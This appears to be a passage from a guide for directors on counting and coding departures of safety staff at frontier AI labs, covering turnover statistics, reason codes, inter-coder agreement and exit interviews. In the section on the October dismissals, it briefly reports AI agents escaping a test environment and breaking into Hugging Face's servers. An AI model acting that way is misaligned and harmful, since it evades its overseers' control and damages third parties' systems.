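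Other estimates are smaller. ATD's *What Is Turnover Contagion?* (2022) cites a finding by Visier, a company that sells personnel analytics, that people were 9.1% more likely to leave after a teammate resigned. That would raise a 15% chance only to about 16.4%. A later Visier analysis, described by NJBIA, a New Jersey business association, put the increase at between 7% and 25%. The risk was highest in very small teams and peaked 70 days after the first departure. A manager's departure can take longer to have an effect. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Understanding how employee turnover unfolds* describes a study of 239 general managers who left a US retailer, where the resulting departures were sometimes delayed. A month without further resignations after a head of safety leaves is therefore weak evidence that none will follow.

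Linked departures make extreme years more common without changing the average. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the 20 people form ten pairs and both members of a pair always leave together. The team still loses three people in an average year, but six or more leave in 18% of normal years instead of 7%. Linked departures also widen the interval around the estimated departure rate. Four departures out of 20 would normally give an interval of 6% to 44%, but if those four people were two pairs, the evidence is equivalent to two departures out of ten, and the interval is 3% to 56%.

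Much weaker links can have a similar effect if they connect the whole team. The variance of the yearly count, a measure of its spread, grows by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r, where n is the number of people and r is the correlation between any two people's decisions. With 20 people and a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the variance nearly doubles. Regulators find the same kind of extra variation when they compare hospitals, and *Statistical Methods for Healthcare Regulation* (2011) allows for it when scoring them.

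A company can't reliably measure the correlation between departures from only a handful, but it can count the separate decisions behind them as well as the people. If four researchers leave to join their former manager's start-up, the report should show four people lost and one decision to follow a manager, because the team has lost four people's work but the directors have learned about only one event. If the four resigned together because executives had released a model against their advice, that is also one event, and the directors should look into it even if the yearly count is normal.

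### Clusters noticed afterwards

Directors often become interested in departures because somebody has noticed several close together. The usual calculations then make the cluster look much rarer than it is, because they treat the month as if it had been chosen in advance. The team of 20 has only about a 0.2% chance of losing three or more people in any given month, but about a 6% chance of losing that many within some 30-day period during the year. If the company has ten such teams, the chance that this will happen to at least one of them is nearly half.

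Green and colleagues give a more striking example. If 1,000 events fall at random over a year, there is less than a 1% chance of eight or more on a given day, but more than a 93% chance that at least one day will have that many.

The mistake can contribute to a wrongful conviction. A Dutch court convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of murder after hearing that the chance of so many deaths and emergencies during her shifts was one in 342 million. Green and colleagues report that prominent statisticians criticised the calculation for using biased data and an unrealistic model, and for wrongly combining results from three hospitals. The true chance may have been as high as one in 25. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010.

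The way people classify events can also create a cluster. In an invented example from the same report, deaths on a ward double for reasons unrelated to a new nurse. If experts label 10% of deaths as suspicious both before and after the nurse arrives, the p-value is 0.59. If they unconsciously label 5% as suspicious before and 15% after, it falls to 0.007. Similarly, someone who already believes a company is neglecting safety could decide, after a few resignations, to count a departing security engineer as safety staff.

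A company that checks many teams can limit false alarms by requiring stronger evidence from each. The simplest correction divides the acceptable false alarm rate by the number of teams. To keep the overall rate at or below 5% across ten teams, each team's rate must be no more than 0.5%. For a team of 20, that raises the threshold from seven departures to nine. With that threshold, the directors would detect only about 11% of doublings in the departure rate in a year, so it makes more sense to choose one or two teams in advance than to check all ten.

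Correcting for a cluster that someone has already noticed is harder, because nobody knows how many other teams, periods and definitions would also have drawn that person's attention. The directors can still ask the people who left why they did so, and they can test the suspicion on new data. If three evaluators resign in May, the committee can write down in June that it will treat six or more departures from the team over the next 12 months as an alarm. The May resignations don't count towards the six. The 7% false alarm rate applies again if the team is back to 20 people when the count starts and the new departures are independent of one another.

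## Working out why people left

The departure rate is the same whether nine people left because a rival offered them double the pay or because executives ignored their test results. The company therefore also has to record why each person left, in a form that directors can compare from year to year.

It can do this with reason codes, which are categories from a fixed list, each entered with the evidence for it. These eight would cover most departures of safety staff from a frontier developer:

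| Code | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Safety concerns about the company | The person thought this company was handling risks badly, for example by releasing a model that had failed a test |
| Concerns about AI in general | The person thought that nobody should be building such models, or not this fast |
| Loss of influence or resources | The person lost authority, staff, computing power or a say in decisions |
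| Pay and equity | The person wanted more money or shares, or could finally sell the shares they had |
| A rival's offer or own start-up | The new work or colleagues attracted the person, apart from the money |
| Research freedom | The person wanted to choose their own projects or publish the results |
| Personal reasons | Health, family, study, rest or a move to another city |
| Dismissal | The company ended the job |

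Coders also need an "unknown" entry, because without one they will guess.

The first two codes are easy to confuse. Where the person went next can help tell them apart, since someone who moves to another frontier developer probably doesn't object to the whole industry. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over the possibility of human extinction, would get at least the code for concerns about AI in general.

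"Dismissal" describes how someone left but not why, so the coder also records the grounds the company gave. If the dismissed person disputes those grounds, the coder also records what that person says the real ones were.

### Why motives mix

Most departures need more than one reason code. In Nolan's August 2026 article on Google DeepMind, three current and two former staff members attributed a run of exits to cash-heavy offers from rivals such as Meta and Microsoft, the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies go public, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and falling morale.

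A researcher who leaves DeepMind for Anthropic might have all four motives. The shares belong under pay and equity. The frustration could go under a rival's offer if the person wanted to work for a company that was ahead. Low morale has no code because it usually results from something else and because a report that "morale was low" would give directors nothing to act on, so the coder should find out what lowered it.

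Some people may have left DeepMind partly because they had less freedom in their research. A former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 expected a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". By 2025 the company had also introduced a tougher internal review of papers and a six-month embargo on some of them, which reportedly made it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in its products. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing. Safety researchers look for such weaknesses, so one who left over a blocked paper might have been objecting to the loss of research freedom, to the company's approach to safety, or to both.

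Where people go next doesn't by itself show why they left. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the 12 months before the article, 25% went to Anthropic. Some may have preferred its approach to safety or wanted its shares, and some were joining friends. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, moved to Anthropic in June 2026, and two AlphaFold colleagues soon followed.

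The five staff members were describing departures in general, and three of them hadn't left. Their account is good evidence that people leave for a mix of reasons, but nobody could use it to classify a particular person's reasons for leaving.

### Weights and evidence

A coder can show the mix of reasons for a departure by weighting each reason in steps of 25%. Finer steps would be false precision, because nobody can tell whether pay was 60% or 65% of someone's reason for leaving.

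Suppose an evaluator at the invented company with 60 safety staff joins a rival that offers twice as many shares. In the exit interview, the evaluator mentions only the shares. But the company's records show that managers refused the evaluator's requests for computing power in March and June. They also show that the evaluator turned down a similar offer the year before, so the money alone was evidently not enough then. A reasonable coding would attribute half of the departure to loss of resources and half to pay.

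To work out why someone left, it helps to ask what would have made them stay. Researchers at frontier developers get so many offers that an offer often explains when someone left and where they went, but not why they were willing to consider it. There may be more than one answer. If an evaluator would have stayed for either computing power or shares, both reasons should get substantial weight in the coding.

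Each code also needs a grade for its evidence:

- **Documented:** a record from before the person gave notice supports the reason, such as a refused request or an objection in the minutes of a meeting.
- **Stated:** the person who left gave the reason, but no earlier record supports it.
- **Inferred:** somebody else worked it out from timing, hints or circumstances.

A reason's grade, which reflects how well it is documented, is separate from its weight, which reflects how much it influenced the decision to leave. For example, someone may have left entirely because of a quarrel that nobody wrote down, even though a family illness at the time was well documented.

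When a person can have several codes, the company can total them in different ways. Suppose safety concerns about the company appear in the records of five of the nine people who left, accounting for three quarters of the decision for each of two people and one quarter for each of the other three. The company could tell directors that five people had safety concerns, that these were the main reason for two, or that they add up to a weighted total of 2.25 departures. All three are correct, but the first two are easier to understand, and the weighted total is mainly useful for ranking the reasons against each other. The company should choose its headline figure before the year begins and show the others beside it.

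### When the accounts conflict

The person who left and the employer often disagree, and the right way to handle this depends on who made the decision.

A resignation is the employee's decision, so the coder should normally accept the employee's account of the motive unless the records contradict it. Companies often respond to a critical resignation by saying the criticism is wrong. Someone can resign over a mistaken belief, so this response doesn't dispute the motive, and the coder should record it without changing the coded reason for leaving.

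A dismissal is the employer's decision, so the dismissed person can only report what managers said and what seemed to lie behind it. The managers know their own motives but have good reason to hide bad ones. Neither account should settle the matter. Someone outside both the research and safety departments can check:

- whether the company began its investigation before or after the person raised a concern
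- whether the rule the person broke existed in writing at the time
- what happened to other employees who did the same thing
- whether the people who decided on the dismissal knew about the concern.

The company should also state its grounds in writing on the day of the dismissal, so that nobody can strengthen them later. If the check is inconclusive, the record keeps both accounts and marks the code "disputed". Nobody should give each side two quarters as a compromise, because that would record both accounts as half right when the facts are still in dispute.

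### Resignations in 2026

The rules can be applied to several departures from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. Only public evidence is available for these, so the reasons can rarely be classed as "documented", although a director with access to the files might be able to use that label more often.

David Robinson gave his reason for leaving in the title of his Atlantic essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026), Robinson had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its preparedness framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. He criticised OpenAI for releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems appeared, and wanted precautions closer to those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI replied that it pauses training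 or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Because OpenAI disputed his criticism but not his motive for leaving, all four quarters go to safety concerns about the company, graded as stated.

Robinson's essay appeared on October 3, two days after the first report that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. The dismissals don't belong in the coded record of his departure unless he or someone else provides evidence that they influenced him. Reuters said only that he had resigned recently, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that TechCrunch, which covered the essay, reported no connection.

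Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist who had spent two years at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay in February. CNN reports that she had "deep reservations" about the company's plans for advertising and warned that ChatGPT could manipulate users in ways nobody yet understands. OpenAI says it will label ads and that they won't influence answers. Hitzig doubted these promises would last because, she said, the company was creating "strong incentives to override its own rules" (Tech Brew, 2026).

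Her motive is as clear as Robinson's, but harder to code. Coders could classify it as a safety concern, because manipulation of users is a harm from an AI model, or as a dispute over privacy and business ethics. The written definition of the code has to specify whether advertising counts, or the answer will depend on the coder.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in the same week with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to CNN, he made only vague references to Anthropic and didn't say why he was leaving, though he wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions". The warning suggests concerns about AI in general. The remark about values could be a complaint about the company, or about people everywhere, including himself. Both codes are inferred, so "unknown" should keep at least half the weight.

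Anthropic thanked Sharma for his work and pointed out that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards. This helps directors judge how much capacity the company lost, but it doesn't explain why he left.

### Departures without a clear reason

Also in February, OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team, which promoted the company's stated aim of making advanced AI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company transferred the team's seven employees to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. Nobody left, so there were no departures to code, but the transfers still belong in those employees' records because they may help explain a later resignation.

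In July, Achiam, one of OpenAI's top safety and policy executives, announced that his last day would be July 24 (Chang, 2026, *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*). He gave no particular reason. According to a Chinese news report (秦, 2026, *任期不足半年，OpenAI首席未来学家宣布将离职*), he said that he had been thinking about leaving for a long time, that the moment felt right, and that he could now pursue the same mission outside a frontier lab. The rest of his message was optimistic about the future of AI.

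吕 (2026), in the press article *OpenAI首席未来学家宣布离职，商业化与安全路线裂痕加剧*, read more into Achiam's exit, calling it typical of an exodus of safety staff and describing the futurist job as a nominal post without the power to review products before launch. The article also gives OpenAI's position that former members of the team were still doing similar work. A coder could infer a loss of influence from this history. But when someone resigns, their own account takes priority, so the inferred code gets at most a quarter of the weight and "unknown" gets the rest.

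Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, also left in July, as OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the merger would give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics thought the merger would make it harder for safety staff to block a launch. If Heidecke agreed with them, his departure would be coded as loss of influence, but he may equally have wanted a change after five years at the company, so the timing supports only an inferred code.

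There is even less evidence about why two other people left. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams at OpenAI, left in July, and that Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, left in August after less than a year. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* calls Bakalar "the latest in a string of safety leaders" to leave, which describes her role but doesn't explain her departure. Someone may leave an ethics job after a few months because executives ignored their advice, the job was a bad fit, or a better one came along. A coder who knows only the person's title and length of service should enter "unknown" as the reason.

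### Disputed dismissals

OpenAI also dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a product-policy executive. CNN, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that the dismissal came after she opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow pornographic content in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, an allegation she called "absolutely false", and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

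The record includes the company's stated grounds and her denial. The safety code is inferred from the order of events, which proves little by itself. An executive in her position may object to something almost every month, so almost any dismissal would follow an objection. A director would want to know when the discrimination complaint arrived, who investigated it and whether the investigators knew of her opposition.

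The October dismissals of Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni involve more evidence and a sharper conflict. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak and Balesni worked on the investigation, and Korbak dealt with METR, the outside evaluator OpenAI brought in.

OpenAI said the three safety researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni wrote that he believed the company had dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

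These general statements can't both be right, but the more specific claims are easier to check. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct but didn't disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR. Korbak said the company told him verbally, not in writing, that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. If so, his messages to METR and the policy in force when he sent them would show whether he broke a rule. The dates are especially important because Korbak and colleagues wrote in their letter that internal policies for the investigation "were being developed in real time".

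Wang said that OpenAI's stated reason was her access to an executive's email. According to the letter, the company gave her that access for recruiting, and she later asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. The letter also says that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. A support ticket and a message to the executive would confirm most of this.

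Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. OpenAI's directors may be able to check the first claim without the files, since some of them would have been in those discussions.

Until someone makes these checks, each of the three gets two codes: dismissal, with OpenAI's grounds, and safety concerns about the company, marked as disputed. Outside opinion shouldn't change these codes. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 20 Democrats in the US House of Representatives had written to the chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. The dismissals therefore had political consequences, but the letter's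 signatories hadn't seen the personnel files either.

### How many departures were about safety

Sharma worked for Anthropic, so OpenAI's board would leave him out. That leaves ten people:

| Person | Month of departure or first report | Codes other than "unknown" | Evidence for the safety or influence code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoë Hitzig | February | Safety concerns about the company, if advertising counts | Stated |
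| Ryan Beiermeister | February | Dismissal; safety concerns about the company | Inferred, disputed |
| Joshua Achiam | July | Loss of influence | Inferred |
| Johannes Heidecke | July | Loss of influence | Inferred |
| Sandhini Agarwal | July | None | None |
| Chloé Bakalar | August | None | None |
| Tomek Korbak | October | Dismissal; safety concerns about the company | Stated, disputed |
| Jasmine Wang | October | Dismissal; safety concerns about the company | Stated, disputed |
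| Mikita Balesni | October | Dismissal; safety concerns about the company | Stated, disputed |
| David Robinson | October | Safety concerns about the company | Stated |

The number of "safety-related" departures depends on which of these codes the company counts:

| Coding rule | People added | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Resigned and gave safety at the company as the reason, not counting advertising | Robinson | 1 |
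| The same, counting advertising | Hitzig | 2 |
| Also dismissals that a dismissed researcher attributes to safety work | Korbak, Wang, Balesni | 5 |
| Also dismissals where the order of events suggests it | Beiermeister | 6 |
| Also an inferred loss of influence | Achiam, Heidecke | 8 |
| Everyone on the list | Agarwal, Bakalar | 10 |

A newspaper could report ten safety departures and a company spokesperson could admit to one for the same year. The largest increase between those two counts comes from the October dismissals, which may have been a single decision affecting three people.

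These totals are not departure rates. The list contains people journalists noticed, so it over-represents senior or outspoken people. Some of them, such as Hitzig, might not appear on a roster of safety roles. A junior evaluator who left quietly for the same reasons as Robinson would be missing from the list.

### Using two coders

Coding involves judgement, so two people should code the same file without seeing each other's answers until both have finished. One could be the person in human resources who decides which departures count as regretted. The other should come from outside the company or from internal audit, because two colleagues who share a manager may agree only because they share a bias.

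Suppose two coders decide whether the record for each of the ten OpenAI departures should include safety concerns about the company. Coder A says yes for Robinson, Hitzig, Beiermeister and the three researchers dismissed in October. Coder B says yes only for Robinson and the three researchers, because B thinks advertising isn't a safety matter and the order of events isn't enough.

| | B says yes | B says no | Total |
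|---|---|---|---|
| A says yes | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| A says no | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **4** | **6** | **10** |

They agree on eight of ten, or 80%. But two people who answered at random would also agree fairly often. Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of agreement between two coders, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

1. A says yes 60% of the time and B 40%, so by chance both would say yes in 0.6 × 0.4 = 24% of cases.
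2. Both would say no in 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of cases.
3. Chance agreement is therefore 48%.
4. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.48) ÷ (1 − 0.48), or about 0.62.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, anything above about 0.6 is substantial agreement.

The two disagreements are more useful than the score, because each shows a gap in the written definitions. If the company decides that manipulation through advertising counts as a safety concern, B's answer on Hitzig changes to yes, which raises agreement to 90% and kappa to 0.80. The coders should then apply the new definition to earlier years.

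Percentage agreement can be badly misleading for a rare code. Suppose two coders each assign "personal reasons" to one leaver out of ten, but to different people. They agree on the other eight, or 80%. They would be expected to agree on 82% by chance, so kappa is about −0.11, slightly worse than random.

Kappa is unstable with so few cases. If the coders in the first example had also disagreed about Wang, kappa would have fallen from 0.62 to 0.44. A company that loses nine people a year should pool several years before drawing conclusions from the score. In the meantime, it can list the disagreements, have a third person settle them, and keep the original answers so that directors can see how many changed.

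Two people classifying the reasons for departures can agree closely and still be wrong, because the reasons employees give may not be the real ones. If everyone who left politely said they wanted a new challenge, two careful classifiers would agree perfectly on that false reason.

### If nobody can know the real reason

A sceptical director might object that this is all guesswork, because people don't fully understand their own decisions and give neater accounts of them afterwards, and the company has an interest in which explanation is accepted. The director might add that reason codes only make speculation look like data.

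The objection is right about any single figure, but the company can report a range. The lower end counts people with strong evidence of a safety reason, either because a record from before they gave notice supports it or because they resigned and stated it themselves. The upper end counts everyone with any evidence of a safety reason, including people whose reason code is disputed or inferred. Next to the range, the company reports how many people left for unknown reasons, because some of them may have had safety reasons too.

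Suppose there is strong evidence that three of the nine people who left the invented company had safety concerns about it, and some evidence that two more did. The range is then three to five people, with one unknown. The year before, it was zero to one, with no unknowns. The ranges don't overlap, so the increase doesn't depend on how strictly the coders judged the evidence. The increase could still be due to chance because the numbers are so small, but the directors have good reason to talk to the people who left.

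Of the ten OpenAI departures, between two and six were safety-related, if advertising counts as a safety matter. That range leaves out four people whose reasons are unclear. Its width comes from four others, all of whom were dismissed. OpenAI holds the investigation files, policies and messages that could settle their cases. Outsiders have to work with the full range, but the company's directors could narrow it by asking for those records.

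Directors can also act on a stated reason without knowing whether it was the real one. Robinson wrote that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care. He may also have been tired or had a better job waiting, but the board could still look up how many days the safety staff had to test each of those 12 models before launch, and whether that number had been falling.

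## Running exit interviews and summarising what leavers say

Anyone coding reasons for departure relies heavily on what leavers told the company. In SHRM's *Making Exit Interviews Work*, Kate McFarlane recalls that the human-resources representative at her exit interview thought she was leaving because of the commute. McFarlane spent the next 20 minutes explaining what was wrong with the firm. A more cautious person would have agreed about the commute, and the company would have recorded the wrong reason.

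Exit interviews can also reveal unreported safety concerns. In draft guidance from 2004, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended exit interviews and surveys to capture concerns that people had not felt comfortable raising while they worked at a plant. At a frontier developer, the person leaving may be the only one who fully understands a particular test, and the interview may be the last easy chance to ask them about it.

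### Who should ask

Human-resources departments usually run exit interviews. Harvard Business Review's *Making Exit Interviews Count* (2016) describes a study of 210 organisations, about three quarters of which held exit interviews. Human resources ran 71% of those programmes, direct supervisors ran 19% and outside consultants ran 1%. Supervisors had a much larger role in a survey of 164 German employees who had resigned from a job, which König, Richter and Isak report in *Exit interviews as a tool to reduce parting employees’ complaints*. Only 67 of the employees had had an exit interview, and 54 of those had it with their direct supervisor.

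The line manager is the worst person to run an exit interview, because the leaver may need a reference from that manager and may be leaving because of them. TemPositions, a staffing firm, says that managers two levels above the leaver typically get more honest answers. But the manager two levels above an evaluator may be the research executive who overruled the evaluator's objection to a release.

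Human resources has less at stake in such a dispute, but it still reports to the executives. An HR generalist may also not know what to ask next when a leaver says a test was run on the wrong version of a model. An outside interviewer is not in the executives' reporting line. Brooks Holtom, a researcher, told SHRM that cost was the only real disadvantage of using one. A frontier developer would have another, because the interviewer must understand the work and have permission to hear confidential details about unreleased models.

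Leavers also have to trust the interviewer. Giacalone (1988), in *Discussion Willingness in the Exit Interview*, asked 99 workers to imagine that they had resigned, that they either trusted or distrusted the personnel manager, and that they felt either good or bad about the company. They rated from 1 to 5 how willing they would be to discuss each of 12 topics. Trust in the manager made a statistically significant difference on eight topics, and feelings about the company on only one. Average willingness to discuss upper management was 3.74 with a trusted interviewer and 3.09 with a distrusted one. Giacalone concluded that an unknown interviewer would be of little help and suggested letting leavers choose their interviewer. However, the participants were only playing roles, and none of the roles involved an unknown interviewer.

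A director could also do the interviews, which would take perhaps ten hours a year for nine leavers. Some leavers would welcome speaking to someone who can order an investigation, but others would assume the director was close to the chief executive. A sensible arrangement is for the board's safety committee to hire an outside interviewer with technical knowledge, let leavers choose someone from human resources instead, and offer a conversation with a director to anyone who wants one.

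### When to ask

Many companies hold the exit interview on the leaver's last day. Johns, in *Human Resource Practitioners' Perceived Usefulness of the Exit Interview Process*, surveyed 57 Australian practitioners, and 87.5% of those who answered the question on timing said the interview took place on the final day. By then the leaver is also busy saying goodbye and returning equipment. Built In's *How to Conduct an Exit Interview* cites Harvard Business Review's advice to hold it halfway between the resignation and the last day, when emotions have cooled but the person is still engaged in the job.

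William Werhane of the consultancy Hay Group suggested in Workforce adding a survey three to six months after departure, when people have some emotional distance from the company.

A safety committee needs one interview before the employee leaves and another a few months later. Suppose an evaluator is leaving on March 29. In mid-March, the evaluator can still open the test logs and point to the entry that worries them, and the company can act before its next release. By July, the evaluator has a new job and may speak more freely about the head of research. The interviewer should ask the same questions both times and keep both sets of dated answers so that any changes are visible.

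According to SHRM, human-resources professionals agree that companies should reserve exit interviews for people who leave voluntarily, because dismissals need a special approach. For dismissed safety staff, that approach should still include an interview. The letter from Korbak and colleagues about their dismissals contained many details that directors could check. An outside interviewer could have collected the same details privately, with the researchers' lawyers present if the researchers wished.

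### What to ask

These eight questions would suit safety staff:

1. What were your three main reasons for leaving, in order, and what would have made you stay?
2. In your last year, did you raise a concern about a model, a safeguard or a release? With whom, when and how?
3. What happened next, and did anyone tell you the outcome?
4. Did you have a concern that you decided not to raise? What stopped you?
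5. Is there anything the company should check before its next release, and where is the evidence?
6. When did you last lack the time, computing power or access you needed to do your job properly?
7. Which parts of your work can nobody else here do yet?
8. Has anything you have signed, or might lose, limited your answers today?

Most of these questions ask about events, because a director can look those up. "Do you think the company takes safety seriously?" would produce opinions that are hard to check and easy to dismiss. The question about what would have made someone stay is less common than one might expect. *The Use of Exit Interviews in the U.S Lodging Industry* (Deale, Stalcup and colleagues, 2008) describes an earlier study in which fewer than half of the Hong Kong hotels that held exit interviews asked whether they could have prevented the departure.

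The interviewer should ask departing safety staff and leavers from the comparator team the same questions. If only safety staff are asked about unanswered concerns, they will mention more of them, and the comparison will show a difference caused by the questionnaire.

### Who may read the answers

In Johns's survey, 47.8% of practitioners said their organisation put a transcript of the exit interview on the employee's file, where a manager could read it before writing a reference or deciding whether to rehire the person. Phil Guilliams, a manager interviewed by SHRM, recalled having to report another manager's bad behaviour after an exit interview. The comments reached the other manager almost immediately, and he lost his temper in the office.

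The interviewer should keep the notes outside the personnel system. The people who code the answers can work from copies without names, and managers need to see only the yearly themes. Guilliams told leavers in advance that he would have to act on reports of crimes, harassment or discrimination. A frontier developer should add immediate danger from a model to that list, and should also tell leavers that a court might order it to hand over the notes.

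The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's draft also recommended giving leavers a way to learn how the company had resolved their concerns. An AI company may not be able to tell a former employee much about its security, but it can at least say that it investigated and fixed the problem.

Many companies do little with what they learn from exit interviews. Of the executives in the Harvard Business Review study who described what happened to the data, most said their companies combined it, but fewer than a third of those companies regularly shared it with senior decision makers. Fewer than a third of executives could name a specific action that had followed from an exit interview.

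### Whether leavers tell the truth

Academic researchers are mostly sceptical about exit interviews. König and colleagues describe a 1969 study by Lefkowitz and Katz that compared the reasons people gave at exit with their answers to a later questionnaire. The two matched only weakly, and people seemed to have withheld opinions and given more socially acceptable reasons at the interview. Giacalone cites a 1971 study in which Hinrichs found no significant correlation between the reasons management's interviewers recorded and those leavers gave in a follow-up postal questionnaire.

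In follow-up phone calls for an Australian study described by HRM Online, former employees who had held back all said they hadn't wanted to burn bridges, and one had been hoping for a reference from his manager. However, about 90% of the practitioners Johns surveyed rated leavers as extremely or somewhat honest.

Holtom's own research is more encouraging. It covered a year of exit interviews at a retail bank and a government agency, followed by a second conversation with 125 of the leavers three to six months later. About 70% gave the same main reason both times, and their top three reasons overlapped by 90%. Holtom took this as evidence that people's reasons for leaving stay much the same after the emotions have faded.

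Consistent answers can still be wrong. Someone who blamed the commute in March may repeat it in July, out of habit or because they still want the reference. Holtom's result is better evidence of stable memories than of candour. Even at face value, it would mean that about three of nine leavers later named a different main reason, which could easily reorder the reasons in a board report. Asking for three reasons, as in the first question above, is safer than asking for one.

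Leavers' candour also depends on how the company handles their answers and on the topic. Deale and colleagues cite research by Feldman and Klaas, who found that people gave their reasons more accurately when the company treated them confidentially and used them only in aggregate. Giacalone and Knouse (1999), in *Willingness to Report Unethical Behavior in Exit Surveys*, asked business students about five kinds of misconduct, from petty dishonesty to illegal corporate activities, and found that they were more willing to discuss some kinds than others. Directors can therefore infer little from leavers' silence about a release decision, even if the same people talked openly about pay.

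Some leavers won't answer. *Are Exit Interviews Really Worthwhile?*, an article on a recruitment site, puts participation at 30% to 35% for paper questionnaires. Deale and colleagues report that three out of four leavers at Sedgwick, an insurance-claims company, completed an online version. At those rates, nine leavers would produce about three sets of answers on paper or about seven online.

Leavers who don't give exit interviews may differ from those who do. Suppose five of nine leavers (56%) had a safety concern, but only two of those five give interviews, while all four of the others do. The company will then hear concerns from two of six interviewees (33%). The company's own choices can add to this bias. König and colleagues found that whether someone had an exit interview depended on how they had resigned. They had predicted that people who left graciously would be more likely to get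 one than people who left angrily.

Their survey also found that leavers who had an exit interview felt more attached to their former employer and complained about it less, apparently because they felt the company had treated them fairly. The interviews may have caused this, or fairer employers may be more likely to hold them. Either way, a company could value exit interviews for keeping former staff quiet, and a board shouldn't treat a lack of public criticism as a sign that leavers had nothing to report.

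### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave its leavers a much stronger reason to stay quiet than the hope of a reference. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in a Vox passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, described an exit agreement that barred former employees from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, which for many people was probably worth millions of dollars.

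Under the terms of one letter, leavers had to sign a release of claims within 60 days to keep their vested units, according to Vox. In two cases Vox reviewed, the termination documents expired after seven days. Vox described the threat to equity as severe and fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley, in a passage carried by AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024).

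OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that he hadn't known about this and that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop". But Business Insider notes that in April 2023 Altman had signed incorporation documents for the company that holds OpenAI's equity. The documents, which Vox published, gave that company wide powers over former employees' equity.

On May 23, 2024, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) says the company was releasing a majority of them from their promises not to criticise it. The company also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its departure documents, according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements*.

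US law already limited agreements of this kind. California's Government Code bars separation agreements that stop people from disclosing unlawful acts at work. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that employers could not offer severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms to employees protected by federal labour law. Those protected employees do not include supervisors.

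Under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, frontier developers may not use a contract to stop covered safety employees from reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. But none of the three rules would clearly protect a research manager who wants to say publicly that the team had only four days to test a model, if the short test broke no law and the danger fell short of catastrophic.

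Company policy can fill some of the gaps. In its October 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing severe risks, Anthropic said that any non-disparagement clause it offered would not stop people from raising safety concerns or disclosing that the clause existed.

An agreement like OpenAI's biases exit interviews. A private answer to the company's interviewer might not have broken the terms, but few people would test that the week they were deciding whether to sign. Talking to an outside interviewer six months later would have been riskier. And because the agreement was secret, a leaver who declined to talk couldn't safely explain why.

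The leavers who spoke publicly were an unusual group. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left without signing the additional confidentiality terms, according to *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Someone prepared to risk millions of dollars to speak probably has stronger views than the average leaver, so public statements from that period may overstate how worried leavers were, while the company's own interviews probably understated it.

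Changing the agreement can also create a false trend. Suppose ten people leave each year and four of them have a serious safety concern. If one of the four mentions it under the old agreement and three do under the new one, the reported share rises from 10% to 30%, although conditions at the company haven't changed. A board should therefore mark the date of each change on its charts. It should also read the current exit agreement, ask which former employees an old one still binds, and promise in writing that nothing said in an exit interview will count as disparagement.

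### Turning the answers into figures

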